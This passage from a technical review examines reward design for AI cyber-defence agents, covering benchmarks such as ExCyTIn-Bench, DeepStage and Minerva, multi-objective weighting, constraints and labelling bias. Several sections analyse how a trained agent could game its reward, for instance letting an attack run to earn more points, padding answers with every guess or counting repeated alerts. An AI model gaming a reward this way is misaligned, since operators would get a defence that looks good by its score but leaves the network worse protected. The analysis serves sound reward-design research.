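If the final answer in the five-stage attack is the theft, this rule gives C a score of 1. B gets 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.624, and A gets 0.026 for a clue four steps from the end. That ranking is reasonable for investigators who arrive after the attack and need to know what the attacker took. For training a defender that could have intervened, the ranking should be close to the reverse.

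### Scores and training on ExCyTIn-Bench

The best model in the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.606, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.582. Both are now outdated, and their successors' scores do not appear to be public. Scores had risen quickly up to that point. OpenAI's o3 had scored 0.456, and SC Media reported 56.2% for GPT-5 in an earlier round of tests.

An average score of 0.606 is hard to interpret because it combines full and partial credit. The model could have answered 61% of the questions correctly and scored zero on the rest, or answered only 34% correctly and scored 0.4 on every other question. Reporting the success rate alongside the average would show which is true.

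The scores also depend heavily on existing alerts. With a limit of 15 steps, GPT-4o scored 0.260 when it could search all the tables, 0.213 without the alert tables, and 0.459 with only the alert tables. All questions and intermediate findings come from alerts, so an agent gets no credit for discovering an attack stage that raised no alert, which is the kind of discovery a security team would value most.

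Wu and colleagues propose using the reward for reinforcement learning but have not done so. They did fine-tune GPT-4o on 253 successful investigations, training it to imitate them. On the two attacks held out from training, its score fell from 0.293 to 0.241 and from 0.364 to 0.091. The larger drop amounts to only about three answers, because that attack has 11 questions. Still, there is no evidence that imitating successful investigations taught the model to investigate new attacks.

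Reinforcement learning might do better, because the model's attempts vary a lot. GPT-4o averaged about 0.29 on a single attempt and 0.62 when Wu and colleagues kept the best of ten. A method that compares attempts would therefore often have both a good one and a bad one. Microsoft, where most of the benchmark's developers work, says its in-house security models rely on feedback from ExCyTIn-Bench to uncover weaknesses, but does not describe training on the reward. No published experiment appears to have used the reward for training.

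### DeepStage and stage-dependent rewards

An agent that can act needs a reward for changing the course of the attack. *DeepStage* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) trained such an agent on a testbed of six Linux machines. A seventh machine attacked them, using MITRE's attack automation tool, Caldera, to run randomised variants of ten attack scripts.

Every five minutes, the system combines machine logs and network alerts into a graph of processes, files, users and connections. One neural network compresses the graph into a summary of 128 numbers. A second network, with memory, processes the sequence of summaries and estimates the probabilities of six attack stages and normal operation. A PPO agent uses these probabilities and the summary to choose among 29 actions. Each action carries a penalty, from 0.01 for baseline monitoring to 0.90 for rolling a machine back to an earlier snapshot.

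The training reward uses the true stage $k$, which the testbed records:

$$R = \alpha_k\, R_{\text{security}} - 0.1\,\beta_k\, C(a)$$

$C(a)$ is the cost of the action. $R_{\text{security}}$ is 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if the stage does not change, and 0 if the attacker advances. These are the typical weights that Phan and colleagues list, with the resulting reward for a step in which the stage stays the same:

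| Stage | Security weight $\alpha$ | Cost weight $\beta$ | Reward if nothing changes, before action costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Reconnaissance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Initial compromise | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Privilege escalation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Lateral movement | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| Command and control | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Exfiltration | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

(Command and control is the stage in which the attacker runs compromised machines through a remote channel.)

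Phan and colleagues wanted the agent to rely on low-disruption monitoring early in an attack and take drastic action later. They explain that the cost weight should typically fall in later stages so that disruption matters less. In their list, however, it rises almost exactly in step with the security weight, so the trade-off between security and disruption hardly changes. Isolating a machine has a cost of 0.8. Judged on the next reward alone, isolation is worthwhile if it lowers the attacker's chance of advancing by about 16 percentage points. This threshold is the same during reconnaissance and lateral movement.

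On a clean network, the cost weight is 0. Taken literally, the formula lets the agent isolate every healthy machine without a penalty.

Even so, the results were good. Phan and colleagues compared DeepStage with a version with every weight set to 1, and with an earlier method that estimates risk from a precomputed map of possible attack paths. Mitigation success is the share of attacks the defender stopped before critical stages such as command and control or exfiltration.

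| Method | Average F1 | Mitigation success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStage | 0.887 | 84.7% |
| DeepStage with equal weights | 0.797 | 76.7% |
| Risk-based method | 0.728 | 68.5% |

Mitigation success is the more useful column because it measures an outcome. By that measure, A would be a success and B and C would be failures. The 8-point gain over equal weights is the best available evidence that stage-dependent rewards help a defender that acts, but it is weak evidence. Phan and colleagues do not give the number of test episodes, repeat the training with different random seeds, or describe any attack scripts kept back for testing. They present the testbed as a proof of concept.

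### Minerva and labels that are partly right

A defender can also recognise an attack stage but describe it imprecisely. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) trained language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to translate security text into standard labels, using 32,000 examples across 16 tasks. Many of the labels are ATT&CK techniques, which have two levels. For example, phishing is T1566, and phishing with a malicious link is the sub-technique T1566.002.

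The reward is 1 for the exact label, 0.5 if the main technique is right but the sub-technique is wrong, missing or unnecessary, and 0 otherwise. Alam and colleagues chose half credit because their sources label the same behaviour at different levels of detail.

The rule does not encourage vague answers, because the most probable label within a technique always earns the most credit on average. Suppose the model assigns a 40% probability to "malicious link", 30% to "malicious attachment" and 30% to the general phishing label. Answering "malicious link" earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 on average, while the general label earns 0.65.

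Some tasks require a set of labels, such as all the tactics in an attack scenario. If $P$ is the predicted set and $T$ the true one, the reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

which falls when the model omits a correct label and when it adds a wrong one. In the five-stage attack, with one label per stage, B would score 2 × 3/(3 + 5) = 0.75 and C would score 0.33. A's attack had only one stage, so if the answer key lists only what took place, A would score 1.

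Alam and colleagues trained the models with GRPO on groups of eight attempts. Partial credit makes it less common for a whole group to score 0 and teach the model nothing. But the rescaling that blunted Canale's larger penalty also affects partial credit. If seven attempts score 0 and one scores $r$, the best attempt gets an advantage of

$$\frac{r - r/8}{\sqrt{7}\,r/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$$

whether $r$ is 1 or 0.5. A half-right label gets the same push as a perfect one if nothing better is in the group. The same would apply to ExCyTIn-Bench's 0.026 for a distant clue.

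With these rewards, the average score of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 12 tests rose from 48.6 to 56.0. On attack scenarios, it named exactly the right technique in 32.0% of cases, up from 17.4%. Alam and colleagues then added a second kind of training for questions where none of the model's eight attempts was fully correct. They showed the model the answer, asked for short justifications, filtered out poor ones, and trained the model to produce the best one without seeing the answer. This raised its accuracy on attack scenarios from 32.0% to 48.4%.

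The test on attack scenarios requires an exact match, so half credit in training cannot have inflated these figures. But none of the reported comparisons removes only the half credit, so it is unclear whether the models would have learned just as much from exact matches alone.

### Credit for watching

Partial credit fails most simply when it rewards detection that doesn't help stop the attack. B, for example, earns 0.6 even though it only watches the attacker reach the customer records. The OpenSec reward has a mild form of this problem, because Barnes gives a point for each correctly identified detail of an incident even if the attacker escapes with the data.

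One remedy is to withhold credit for detecting a stage until the defender has acted and the attacker has failed to reach the next stage. B then gets nothing. This remedy suits an agent that can contain machines itself. For an agent that only raises alerts, the credit should depend on whether someone could still have acted on them, as in the calculation with the analyst.

DeepStage comes closest to testing whether it helps to leave detection out of the reward. Its reward depends on whether the attacker advances, stays or falls back, and has no term for detection. Phan and colleagues did not train a comparison agent that was rewarded for detections, so the benefit of leaving them out is unknown.

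### Letting the attack run

A more serious problem is that a longer attack has more stages to detect, so the defender can earn more by letting it continue. Suppose a defender can detect every stage, can end the attack at any time, and earns 1 point per stage detected. It earns 1 point if it ends the attack at the phishing email and 5 if it waits for the theft. A bonus for stopping the attack doesn't help if the agent can get the same bonus at the last stage.

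Dividing by the number of stages that took place, as in the set-overlap example, removes the advantage of waiting. A then scores 1 for detecting one stage out of one. But a perfect detector also scores 1 if it lets all five stages happen, so stopping the attack sooner still doesn't raise its score.

The DeepStage formula has a similar flaw. It gives 0.15 per step for a clean network and 1.00 per step for an attacker who remains at the exfiltration stage. Suppose the attacker is already there with 20 steps left. Ignoring action costs and discounting, doing nothing earns 20 points, while driving the attacker out completely earns 4.85 (2 at once, then 0.15 for each of the 19 remaining steps). The agent could also let the attacker move back and forth between lateral movement and command and control, which earns 1.5 for each retreat and 0 for each advance, an average of 0.75 per step.

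The trained agent evidently did not learn to do this in most episodes, since it stopped 84.7% of attacks before the critical stages. Perhaps the attack scripts rarely stayed in one stage for long, or the code differs from the published formula. The flaw comes from the stage weights. With equal weights, the agent earns 0.5 when the attacker stays put, whatever the stage, and averages the same when the attacker moves back and forth, so a long attack earns it no more than a clean network. But the version with equal weights stopped fewer attacks, so removing the weights would fix the flaw at the expense of weaker defense.

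A better remedy is potential-based shaping, with a potential that falls at each stage the attacker reaches, so the agent earns nothing extra when the attacker repeatedly advances and retreats. Nobody appears to have tested a potential based on attack stages. Subtracting the actual loss at each stage is simpler. In the example, A would lose 1 point and the other two would lose 100, so there would be no reason to wait.

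### One event, many alerts

A single action by an attacker can set off many alerts. A 47-minute ransomware campaign, one of the eight attacks in ExCyTIn-Bench, produced 2,770 alerts. With a reward of 0.01 per alert flagged, an agent could earn 27.7 points from that attack by repeating the same discovery. It would also learn to concentrate on noisy stages, which existing detectors already cover well.

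Some of the repetition comes from detection rules that run at regular intervals and report the same activity again. Wu and colleagues removed repeated alerts before building their graphs, and their scoring rule counts each finding at most once. The obvious remedy for a training reward is similar, which is to group alerts by stage and credit each stage only once.

Grouping does not help when alerts about different stages have a common cause. If one log entry reveals both the stolen login and the move to the file server, B gets credit twice for one discovery. A designer could instead reward the agent according to how much its belief in what really happened increases. If the first alert raises its belief in lateral movement from 10% to 80%, and a second, closely related alert raises it to 82%, the rewards would be 0.70 and 0.02.

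This approach needs the true stage and a well-calibrated belief, so it is practical only in a simulator. No one seems to have tested either remedy directly by training otherwise identical agents with and without double counting.

### Long lists of guesses

If a reward counts correct findings and ignores wrong ones, an agent can get the highest score by listing everything. ExCyTIn-Bench has this weakness. Its judge, GPT-4o, accepts an answer that names two accounts when only one is right. The security experts whom Wu and colleagues consulted agreed that narrowing a search to two addresses is useful. A list of two hundred would not be, but the published rule doesn't limit how many an answer can name.

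Partial credit has the same weakness because the scoring program looks for intermediate findings anywhere in the submission. An agent trained on this reward could learn to paste in every account and address it came across. Wu and colleagues checked 163 graded results by hand and found no errors in the judge's decisions, but the answers came from models that had not been trained against the judge, which makes them much easier to grade correctly than answers from an agent that had.

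Scoring answers by set overlap is a good way to keep an agent from earning full marks by listing every option. Minerva's label set includes 44 mitigations, or recommended countermeasures. If three are correct for a given attack, a reward that counts only correct items would give full marks to an answer that lists all 44. $F_1$ gives that answer 6/47, or about 0.13, while an answer that lists three mitigations, two of them correct, earns 0.67.

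Models that Alam and colleagues trained with this rule improved at recommending mitigations, but the researchers did not compare the rule with a more lenient one. Another of their tasks, naming the group behind an attack, has a loophole. The reward is 1 if any name in the model's list is correct, so a list of every known group would earn the full reward. The results cannot show whether the models exploited this, because the task supplies only 779 of the 32,000 training examples and is not among the 12 tests. Accepting only one name or applying $F_1$ there too would close the loophole.

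### Valid routes missing from the answer key

Investigators can reach the same conclusion in different ways, but an answer key usually contains only one of them. In one ExCyTIn-Bench question, the agent starts from a suspicious sign-in and has to identify the account behind a malicious inbox rule. The reference solution finds the user's ID, then looks up the account. GPT-4o found the ID, then found the number of a relevant message in the email logs and used that to find the account. It scored 1 because its final answer was right. If it had submitted the message number instead, it would have received no credit for finding it, even though it was one step from the answer.

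Missing routes may be fairly common, judging by the scores. The average across the models tested fell, as expected, from 0.347 for questions with one link to 0.249 for three links and 0.237 for five, but it rose to 0.328 for seven. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of the long paths have easier alternatives missing from their graph, though only 31 questions have seven links.

ExCyTIn-Bench gives full marks for a correct answer by any route, so an agent isn't penalized for skipping the expected steps. Microsoft's CTI-REALM, however, which tests whether agents can write detection rules for new threats, adds up rewards from five checkpoints, with 6.5 of the 10 points for the final detection (*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, 2026). An agent that writes a perfect rule but skips the expected intermediate steps could lose up to 35% of the reward. Training on that reward would teach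 it to follow the expected procedure even when a shorter one would work.

For unfinished investigations, a designer could list more routes in the answer key or accept any finding that the logs support and that narrows down the answer. *DiagChain* (2026) describes a wider move towards scoring intermediate progress and use of evidence as well as final accuracy. So far this work concerns evaluation and does not establish whether agents trained on such scores investigate better. A defender that acts on the network needs no list of approved steps, because a simulator can check directly how far the attacker has got. DeepStage's security term uses this approach, giving the same credit for resetting a password as for isolating a machine if both push the attacker back from the same stage.

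## Handling several goals at once

An organisation under attack wants to evict the attacker while keeping confidentiality (outsiders cannot read its data), integrity (they cannot change it) and availability (users can reach the services they need). These goals can conflict. For example, restoring a server may stop a data theft but take the database offline.

The usual solution is to score each goal separately and add up the scores:

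$$R = w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + \dots + w_nR_n$$

The designer picks the weights $w_i$ before training, as in the CAGE 2 reward, and the agent learns only from the total. O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) object in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* that the operator cannot change the trade-off later without retraining the agent.

A company's security priorities can change within an hour. On payday, it may tolerate a suspicious login to keep its payroll system running. If it then sees in the logs that someone is copying salary records, it may prefer an outage to further theft. Once the intruder is gone, it may care most about whether anyone altered the bank details. An agent trained with one set of reward weights applies the same trade-off between these goals throughout.

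A weighted sum can also rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose one policy scores 10 for security and 0 for availability, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always totals 4 and at least one of the other two policies totals 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the compromise the best policy.

### Measuring damage under different priorities

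Weights are easier to change in a measurement than in a trained agent. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, score the damage from an attack, which they call the resilience drop, as

$$\Delta R = \sum_i w_i \sum_j n_j\, c_{ij}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of steps in which the attacker disrupted server $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the harm each disruption does to goal $i$. Dividing by the largest possible value gives a score between 0 and 1.

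One example is a payroll network with an authentication server, a database and a web server. In one attack, a PPO defender let the attacker disrupt the web server 126 times. If the web server matters for integrity and availability but not for confidentiality, and every $c_{ij}$ that applies is 1, equal weights give a drop of 84 before scaling. Raising the weight on availability to 0.8 and lowering the other two to 0.1 increases the drop to about 113. An emergency service might choose the second set of weights, while a company with trade secrets might put most of the weight on confidentiality.

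Cadet and colleagues compared five defenders over 100 attacks on each of five networks. The ranking was the same under all three sets of priorities they tried. The best defender was a PPO agent restricted to recovery actions when it saw signs of compromise and encouraged to place decoys otherwise. In an earlier test on one network, it allowed 2 disruptions per episode, compared with 99 for plain PPO and 964 for a defender that only watched. The averages obscure some bad cases, such as the 16% of attacks on one network in which plain PPO's resilience fell about twice as far as average.

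The measure has a serious gap as a guide to availability because it counts only disruptions caused by the attacker. A web server that the defender spends all day restoring still counts as fully available. Anyone using the measure as a training reward would have to add the downtime caused by the defender and choose the weights and harm values.

### A limit enforced by a rising penalty

Operators may find it easier to state a limit than a weight, for example "no more than three wrongful isolations a day". If $C$ is the average number per day and $B$ the limit, training maximises

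$$\text{return} - \lambda\,(C - B)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a penalty for each wrongful isolation. After every round of training, the algorithm updates it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C-B)\big)$$

The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast.

Suppose that each day brings 20 suspicious machines. Five have a 20% chance of being compromised, five have 40%, five have 60% and five have 80%. A correct isolation earns 1 point, and $\eta$ is 0.05. By the break-even rule for false positives, the agent isolates a machine when its chance of compromise is above $\lambda/(\lambda+1)$. If the agent adapts fully in each round, training proceeds like this:

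| Round | Penalty $\lambda$ | Isolation threshold | Wrongful isolations per day | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 10 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 26% | 6 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 33% | 6 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 39% | 6 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 44% | 3 | 0 |

The agent ends up isolating ten machines a day, seven of them compromised, and leaving three other compromised machines alone. The designer had to decide that three wrongful isolations a day were acceptable, but did not have to guess the penalty of 0.8.

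The limit applies to the average number of wrongful isolations, so the agent can exceed it on some days. With a limit of four, the agent in this example would keep switching, making three wrongful isolations in two of every three rounds and six in the other. The multiplier also stops adapting when training ends, so the agent may break the limit on a network where real attacks are rarer.

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) used multipliers in CAGE 4. It set limits of 50 restores, 20 firewall changes and 10 restores without a visible alert for each 500-step episode.

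| Defender | Restores per episode | Episodes over the restore limit | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0% | −6,792 |
| Acts at random | 426.1 | 100% | −5,149 |
| Trained without limits | 355.4 | 100% | −3,979 |
| Trained with limits | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 |

The limits kept restores down, but the agent's return was slightly worse than a do-nothing defender's, and doing nothing also satisfies every limit. Silva treats the lost return as a tradeoff for operational safety. The measured loss is probably an overestimate, because each agent trained for only 200 episodes. Silva reports that the best rule-based entry in CAGE 4 averaged −113, so none of these agents defended the network well.

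It is also unclear how much the multipliers contributed. Once an agent had used up a budget, a separate rule blocked further actions of that kind. This kept any overrun small, so the multipliers had little to respond to. Silva did not test the rule and the multipliers separately.

The limit on unjustified restores has a loophole too. A restore counts as unjustified only if the agent sees no alert on any machine, so when one machine has an alert, the agent can restore a different one without it counting toward the limit. This rule is practical on a real network because it doesn't require knowing the true state, but it undercounts false positives. Designers have to decide what to count and what the agent should do if it reaches the limit during an attack.

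### Limits on the worst episodes

A limit on average harm can still permit a rare disaster. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst 5% of episodes in the earlier comparisons, can also be a training constraint:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[G] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(G) \ge -b$$

$G$ is the return. Suppose policy A averages −10 overall and −100 in its worst 5%, while policy B averages −14 and −30. Ordinary training would select A for its higher overall average, but setting $b = 50$ allows only B.

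The designer has to choose the size of the tail and the acceptable loss. A tail of 100% gives the ordinary average, and a tail close to zero gives the worst case (*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, 2023).

CVaR also offers some protection against a wrong simulator. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) shows that CVaR equals the worst average return possible when outcomes may be more likely than the simulator assumes, up to a set factor. For a 5% tail, that factor is 20. This is useful in cyber defence, where designers have to guess how common each attack is, but it doesn't protect against attacks that never occur in the simulator.

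Nobody appears to have trained a defensive cyber agent under a true CVaR constraint. Bates and colleagues (2026) cite methods for doing so but measured tail risk only after training. Silva tried a simpler method, training an agent only on the worst tenth of episodes in each batch. That agent averaged −5,131 overall and −6,509 in its worst tenth of episodes, while a similar agent trained on all episodes averaged −3,937 and −6,226. This is weak evidence against the idea, because each result comes from one training run and the ordinary agent trained for twice as long. Learning only from the worst episodes also discards most of the data.

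Silva's larger system combines multipliers with a CVaR term, whose stated purpose is to give the worst episodes more influence on learning. But the published formula subtracts this term, so taken literally, it gives the worst episode in a batch of eight 10% less influence.

### A policy for each set of weights

Another option is to keep the scores for different goals separate and train a range of policies for the operator to choose from. The reward becomes a vector with one entry per goal. O'Driscoll and colleagues used a version of PPO that calculates a separate advantage for each goal and then combines them:

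$$A = w_1A_1 + w_2A_2$$

Each training run still uses fixed weights, so they repeated it for eleven sets. Their defender protected an enlarged CAGE 2 network for 512 steps. One goal was the ordinary CAGE 2 reward, and the other was user access, measured by how many network ports a green agent could reach on randomly chosen machines. These are four of the eleven results:

| Weight on defence | Weight on access | Defence score | Access score |
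|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −873 | 3,662 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0 | 1 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

Moving from the first policy to the third doubles access but loses 472 points of defence. Moving from the third to the last adds only 681 points of access and loses another 3,418 points of defence. An operator could see from this table that the last policy is rarely worth choosing, but could not see that from a single weighted score.

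A Pareto front is a set of policies in which no policy is worse than another on every goal. Two of the eleven policies were not on the front because another policy beat them on both goals, so changing the weights does not guarantee a useful new option. O'Driscoll and colleagues also tried combining the goals non-linearly, which can find compromises that a weighted sum misses. Some of the resulting policies scored slightly better, but more policies clustered at the extremes.

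Switching between two of the policies halfway through an episode changed the defender's behaviour as intended. The main drawback is the number of training runs. Each policy took about four hours to train, so eleven took about two days. Four goals with weights in steps of 0.1 give 286 combinations, which would take about 48 days on the same machine.

A single network that covers every trade-off would avoid this. O'Driscoll and colleagues trained one that takes the desired score for each goal as an input, but it behaved much the same whatever scores they requested. They attribute this to randomness in the game, because the method does not distinguish good decisions from lucky results.

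The access score may also be misleading, because the defender can raise it by starting extra services, and the only services it can start in CAGE 2 are decoys, which are useless to real users. Separate goals give the operator a choice, but someone still has to define each goal, decide which weights to train and pick a policy during the incident.

### Giving the agent a goal

Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, let the goal vary within training. Each task pairs a goal, which the agent either meets or misses, with a measure of disruption $x$ to keep low. They wrote 43 such pairs. The simplest requires the agent to act when an attacker is active and otherwise do nothing. One of the hardest requires it to trick the attacker into compromising a fake machine, with few actions and few failed connections for users. At the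 end of an episode, the agent receives

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-x^2} + \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if it met the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Meeting the goal always earns more than 0.5 and missing it never does, so the goal ranks strictly ahead of disruption when outcomes are certain. An agent that is unsure of success still faces a trade-off. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the reward by about 0.32 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of meeting the goal by more than 63 percentage points. The formula therefore implies an exchange rate between disruption and the goal, although nobody chose it as a weight.

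Agents trained on gradually harder and more varied tasks stopped attacks better than agents trained on one fixed task, even when facing a denial-of service attack (flooding a service with traffic) that they had not seen in training. But when there was no attack, the agents trained on one task kept services running better. Broader training can therefore improve results on one goal while worsening them on another. The networks and attackers varied along with the goals, so the results do not show how much the variety of goals helped.

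In a separate experiment, Molina-Markham and colleagues gave the agent a code for the current goal as an input. They used only six goals, all of which the agent could master reasonably well, and did not test changing the goal during an attack.

### Adjusting a trained policy

Mujtaba and colleagues, who work at the software company Kitware, developed a method that leaves the trained policy alone and changes how the agent chooses its actions. At every step, it mixes two sets of action probabilities:

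$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{reward}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{priority}}(a)$$

The first policy comes from a PPO agent trained on the CAGE 2 reward. The second comes from a scoring rule that favours actions serving the chosen priority, such as restoring the database when the priority is confidentiality. If the first policy gives that restore a 2% probability and the second gives it 30%, mixing them with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives it 16%. An operator can change $\alpha$ at any time without retraining.

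An adaptive version sets $\alpha$ to 1 when the agent observes that the attacker is disrupting a server tied to the priority, and to 0 otherwise. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) describes earlier defenders that switch between policies when the attacker's behaviour changes. The Kitware agent instead switches to protect a stated priority.

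The test network had the three payroll servers from Cadet and colleagues' example, but Mujtaba and colleagues left these servers out of the CAGE 2 reward. The PPO agent therefore had no reason to protect them. For comparison, they also retrained PPO with a bonus for actions that served the priority. These are the results on 16 hosts with confidentiality as the priority, against an attacker that targets the payroll servers:

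| Defender | CAGE 2 reward | Resilience drop |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| PPO alone ($\alpha = 0$) | −588 | 0.61 |
| Equal mix ($\alpha = 0.5$) | −991 | 0.29 |
| Priority policy alone ($\alpha = 1$) | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive switch | −970 | 0.28 |
| PPO retrained with the largest bonus | −723 | 0.27 |

The equal mix halved the damage but lowered the reward by about 400 points. Using the priority policy alone lowered the reward by another 2,657 points and gave almost no further protection. The adaptive switch was only slightly better than the equal mix. Retraining was the best option on this small network.

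Retraining failed on larger networks, most clearly when the priority was availability, which depends on all the payroll servers:

| Hosts | Reward: PPO alone | Reward: monitoring only | Reward: adaptive | Resilience drop: adaptive | Resilience drop: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −588 | −3,199 | −1,842 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 31 | −1,054 | −5,483 | −5,353 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 46 | −2,102 | −8,343 | −11,206 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
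| 61 | −2,358 | −9,248 | −17,074 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

With 61 hosts, retraining protected the payroll servers no better than PPO alone. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus signal became too rare or too weak as the number of possible actions grew, but they did not test this.

The adaptive agent kept protecting the payroll servers but lost a great deal of reward in doing so. On the two largest networks, it earned less reward than a defender that only watched. One likely reason is that an undisturbed attacker settles on a payroll server, where its attacks do not affect the reward, while an attacker that keeps losing those servers spreads through the rest of the network. The size of the loss therefore depends partly on the decision to leave the payroll servers out of the reward.

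The adaptive agent's results also depended on the attacker. On the 61-host network, it reduced the resilience drop from 0.69 to 0.14 against an attacker that headed straight for the payroll servers, and lost only about 300 points of reward. It lost no reward against an attacker that ignored those servers.

It is less clear that retraining fails for confidentiality. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise the alignment score, the share of steps in which the agent chose an action that served the priority. The retrained agent's score fell from 0.90 with 16 hosts to 0.06 with 61. Yet at 61 hosts its resilience drop was close to the adaptive agent's (0.35 versus 0.32) and its reward was slightly better, so a low alignment score does not always mean poor protection.

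The priorities in these tests are proxies. The researchers chose which servers stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and gave the three goals weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in the resilience drop. They also counted restoring a server in favour of availability, although it takes the server offline. A real organisation would have to make these choices itself, and also decide who may change $\alpha$ and what should trigger the switch. In this study, the trigger comes only after the attacker has disrupted a server. That may be soon enough to limit an outage, but restoring a server cannot undo the theft of its data.

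## From simulator rewards to real networks

An agent can earn a high reward in training and still defend a real network badly, either because the simulator was unrealistic or because the reward left out something important. In November 2025, 25 practitioners from universities, companies and governments met online to discuss this problem. Hicks and colleagues used the discussion to develop a framework that distinguishes two gaps between simulators and real networks.

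The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, including its users and attackers, and the real one. A simulated attacker that always takes the same route widens this gap. The modelling gap is the difference between the defence problem and the version of it presented to the agent through its observations, actions, step timing and reward. Training on a live company network would eliminate the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap, because someone would still have to decide what the agent observes and how many points it loses for an hour's outage.

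The practitioners advise designers to justify each reward term by an operational goal and to record the reasons. Designers should check whether the reward scores very different events equally, as CAGE 2 does for restoring a laptop and restoring the operational server. They should prefer a few reachable rewards tied to the goal over an elaborate sum. They should judge the trained agent by what happens to the network, such as which hosts the attacker reaches and where the agent acts, because the average reward measures only how well the agent maximised that reward.

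The workshop paper reports expert opinion. Participants wrote answers on a shared whiteboard and discussed them, and the organisers then looked for recurring themes. The paper also cites the Yawning Titan experiments for its advice on sparse rewards and its warning about turn order, but Hicks and Bates helped write both those studies and the workshop paper. The workshop therefore adds practical experience but no independent test of those results.

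### The labelling problem

A simulator computes penalties from a complete record of the attack, but a real security team may learn what happened late, in part or never. The team would need a substitute for that record to compute a reward, and every available substitute introduces a bias.

Analysts' verdicts are the most obvious source of labels. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 alerts of a certain kind are genuine, and that analysts recognise 6 of them and close the other 4 as harmless. The labels then imply a 6% chance of an attack instead of 10%. If containment is worthwhile only when the chance is above 8%, the agent wrongly learns to ignore all of these alerts. When it contains one of the 4 missed intrusions, it receives a false-positive penalty for a correct decision. Intrusions that raise no alert get no verdict, so the agent isn't penalised for missing them. The agent's own actions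 can also make the labels less accurate, since rebuilding a machine may destroy the evidence an analyst needs.

Red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers break into the network and log what they do, give much more complete labels. But they cover only the techniques those attackers choose, over a short period in which attacks are unusually common. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) shows how one attacker can shape a whole system. The researchers used Lore, an automated red-team tool, on a test network run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. They ran Lore and simulated staff for a week, then classified the resulting alerts to decide which ones the defending agent should receive as signs of an attack. They acknowledge the bias this introduces. A different attacker might set off alerts outside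 that list, and the agent would not receive them. Lore also had no instructions to steal anything, so the researchers counted a machine's data as read and altered once Lore could run commands there with elevated rights.

Replayed incidents can come from real attackers, but a recording does not react to the defender. If the agent isolates a server at minute 10, the log still shows the attacker using it at minute 20. So replay can test whether an agent recognises an attack, but not whether its response would have worked. Archives also contain only the incidents that somebody discovered.

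Planted decoys give very reliable positive labels because ordinary users have little reason to log in to a fake server, but an untouched decoy is only weak evidence that the network is clean. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) tested two scripted attackers on a network of eight virtual machines. The cautious one leaves a machine at the first sign of deception, while the bold one continues if the target looks valuable. A simple rule-based defender planted decoys and isolated any machine where a decoy or privilege-escalation alert went off. Compared with doing nothing, it reduced losses by 69% against the bold attacker but only 22% against the cautious one. A reward based on decoy alerts would probably teach the agent mainly about careless intruders.

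Combining decoy logs, analysts' verdicts and the incident archive helps only where they miss different intrusions. An intruder who avoids decoys and raises no alerts appears in none of them.

### What security teams measure

Security teams commonly track how long they take to detect an intrusion, how long they take to respond, how long services are down and how much work falls on analysts. The CAGE 2 reward covers these unevenly:

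| Operational measure | Closest term in CAGE 2 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | None | Unnoticed and ignored intrusions bring the same penalty |
| Time to respond | −0.1 or −1 per step of compromise | How long a step lasts in real time |
| Service downtime | −1 per restore, −10 per impact | How long the service is down and who needs it |
| Analyst workload | None | Time spent on reviews and false alarms, including the alert fatigue they cause |

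The best-known measure of detection is dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11, based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's incident-response business. Mandiant (2026) links the increase to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often on network-edge devices that lack standard monitoring.

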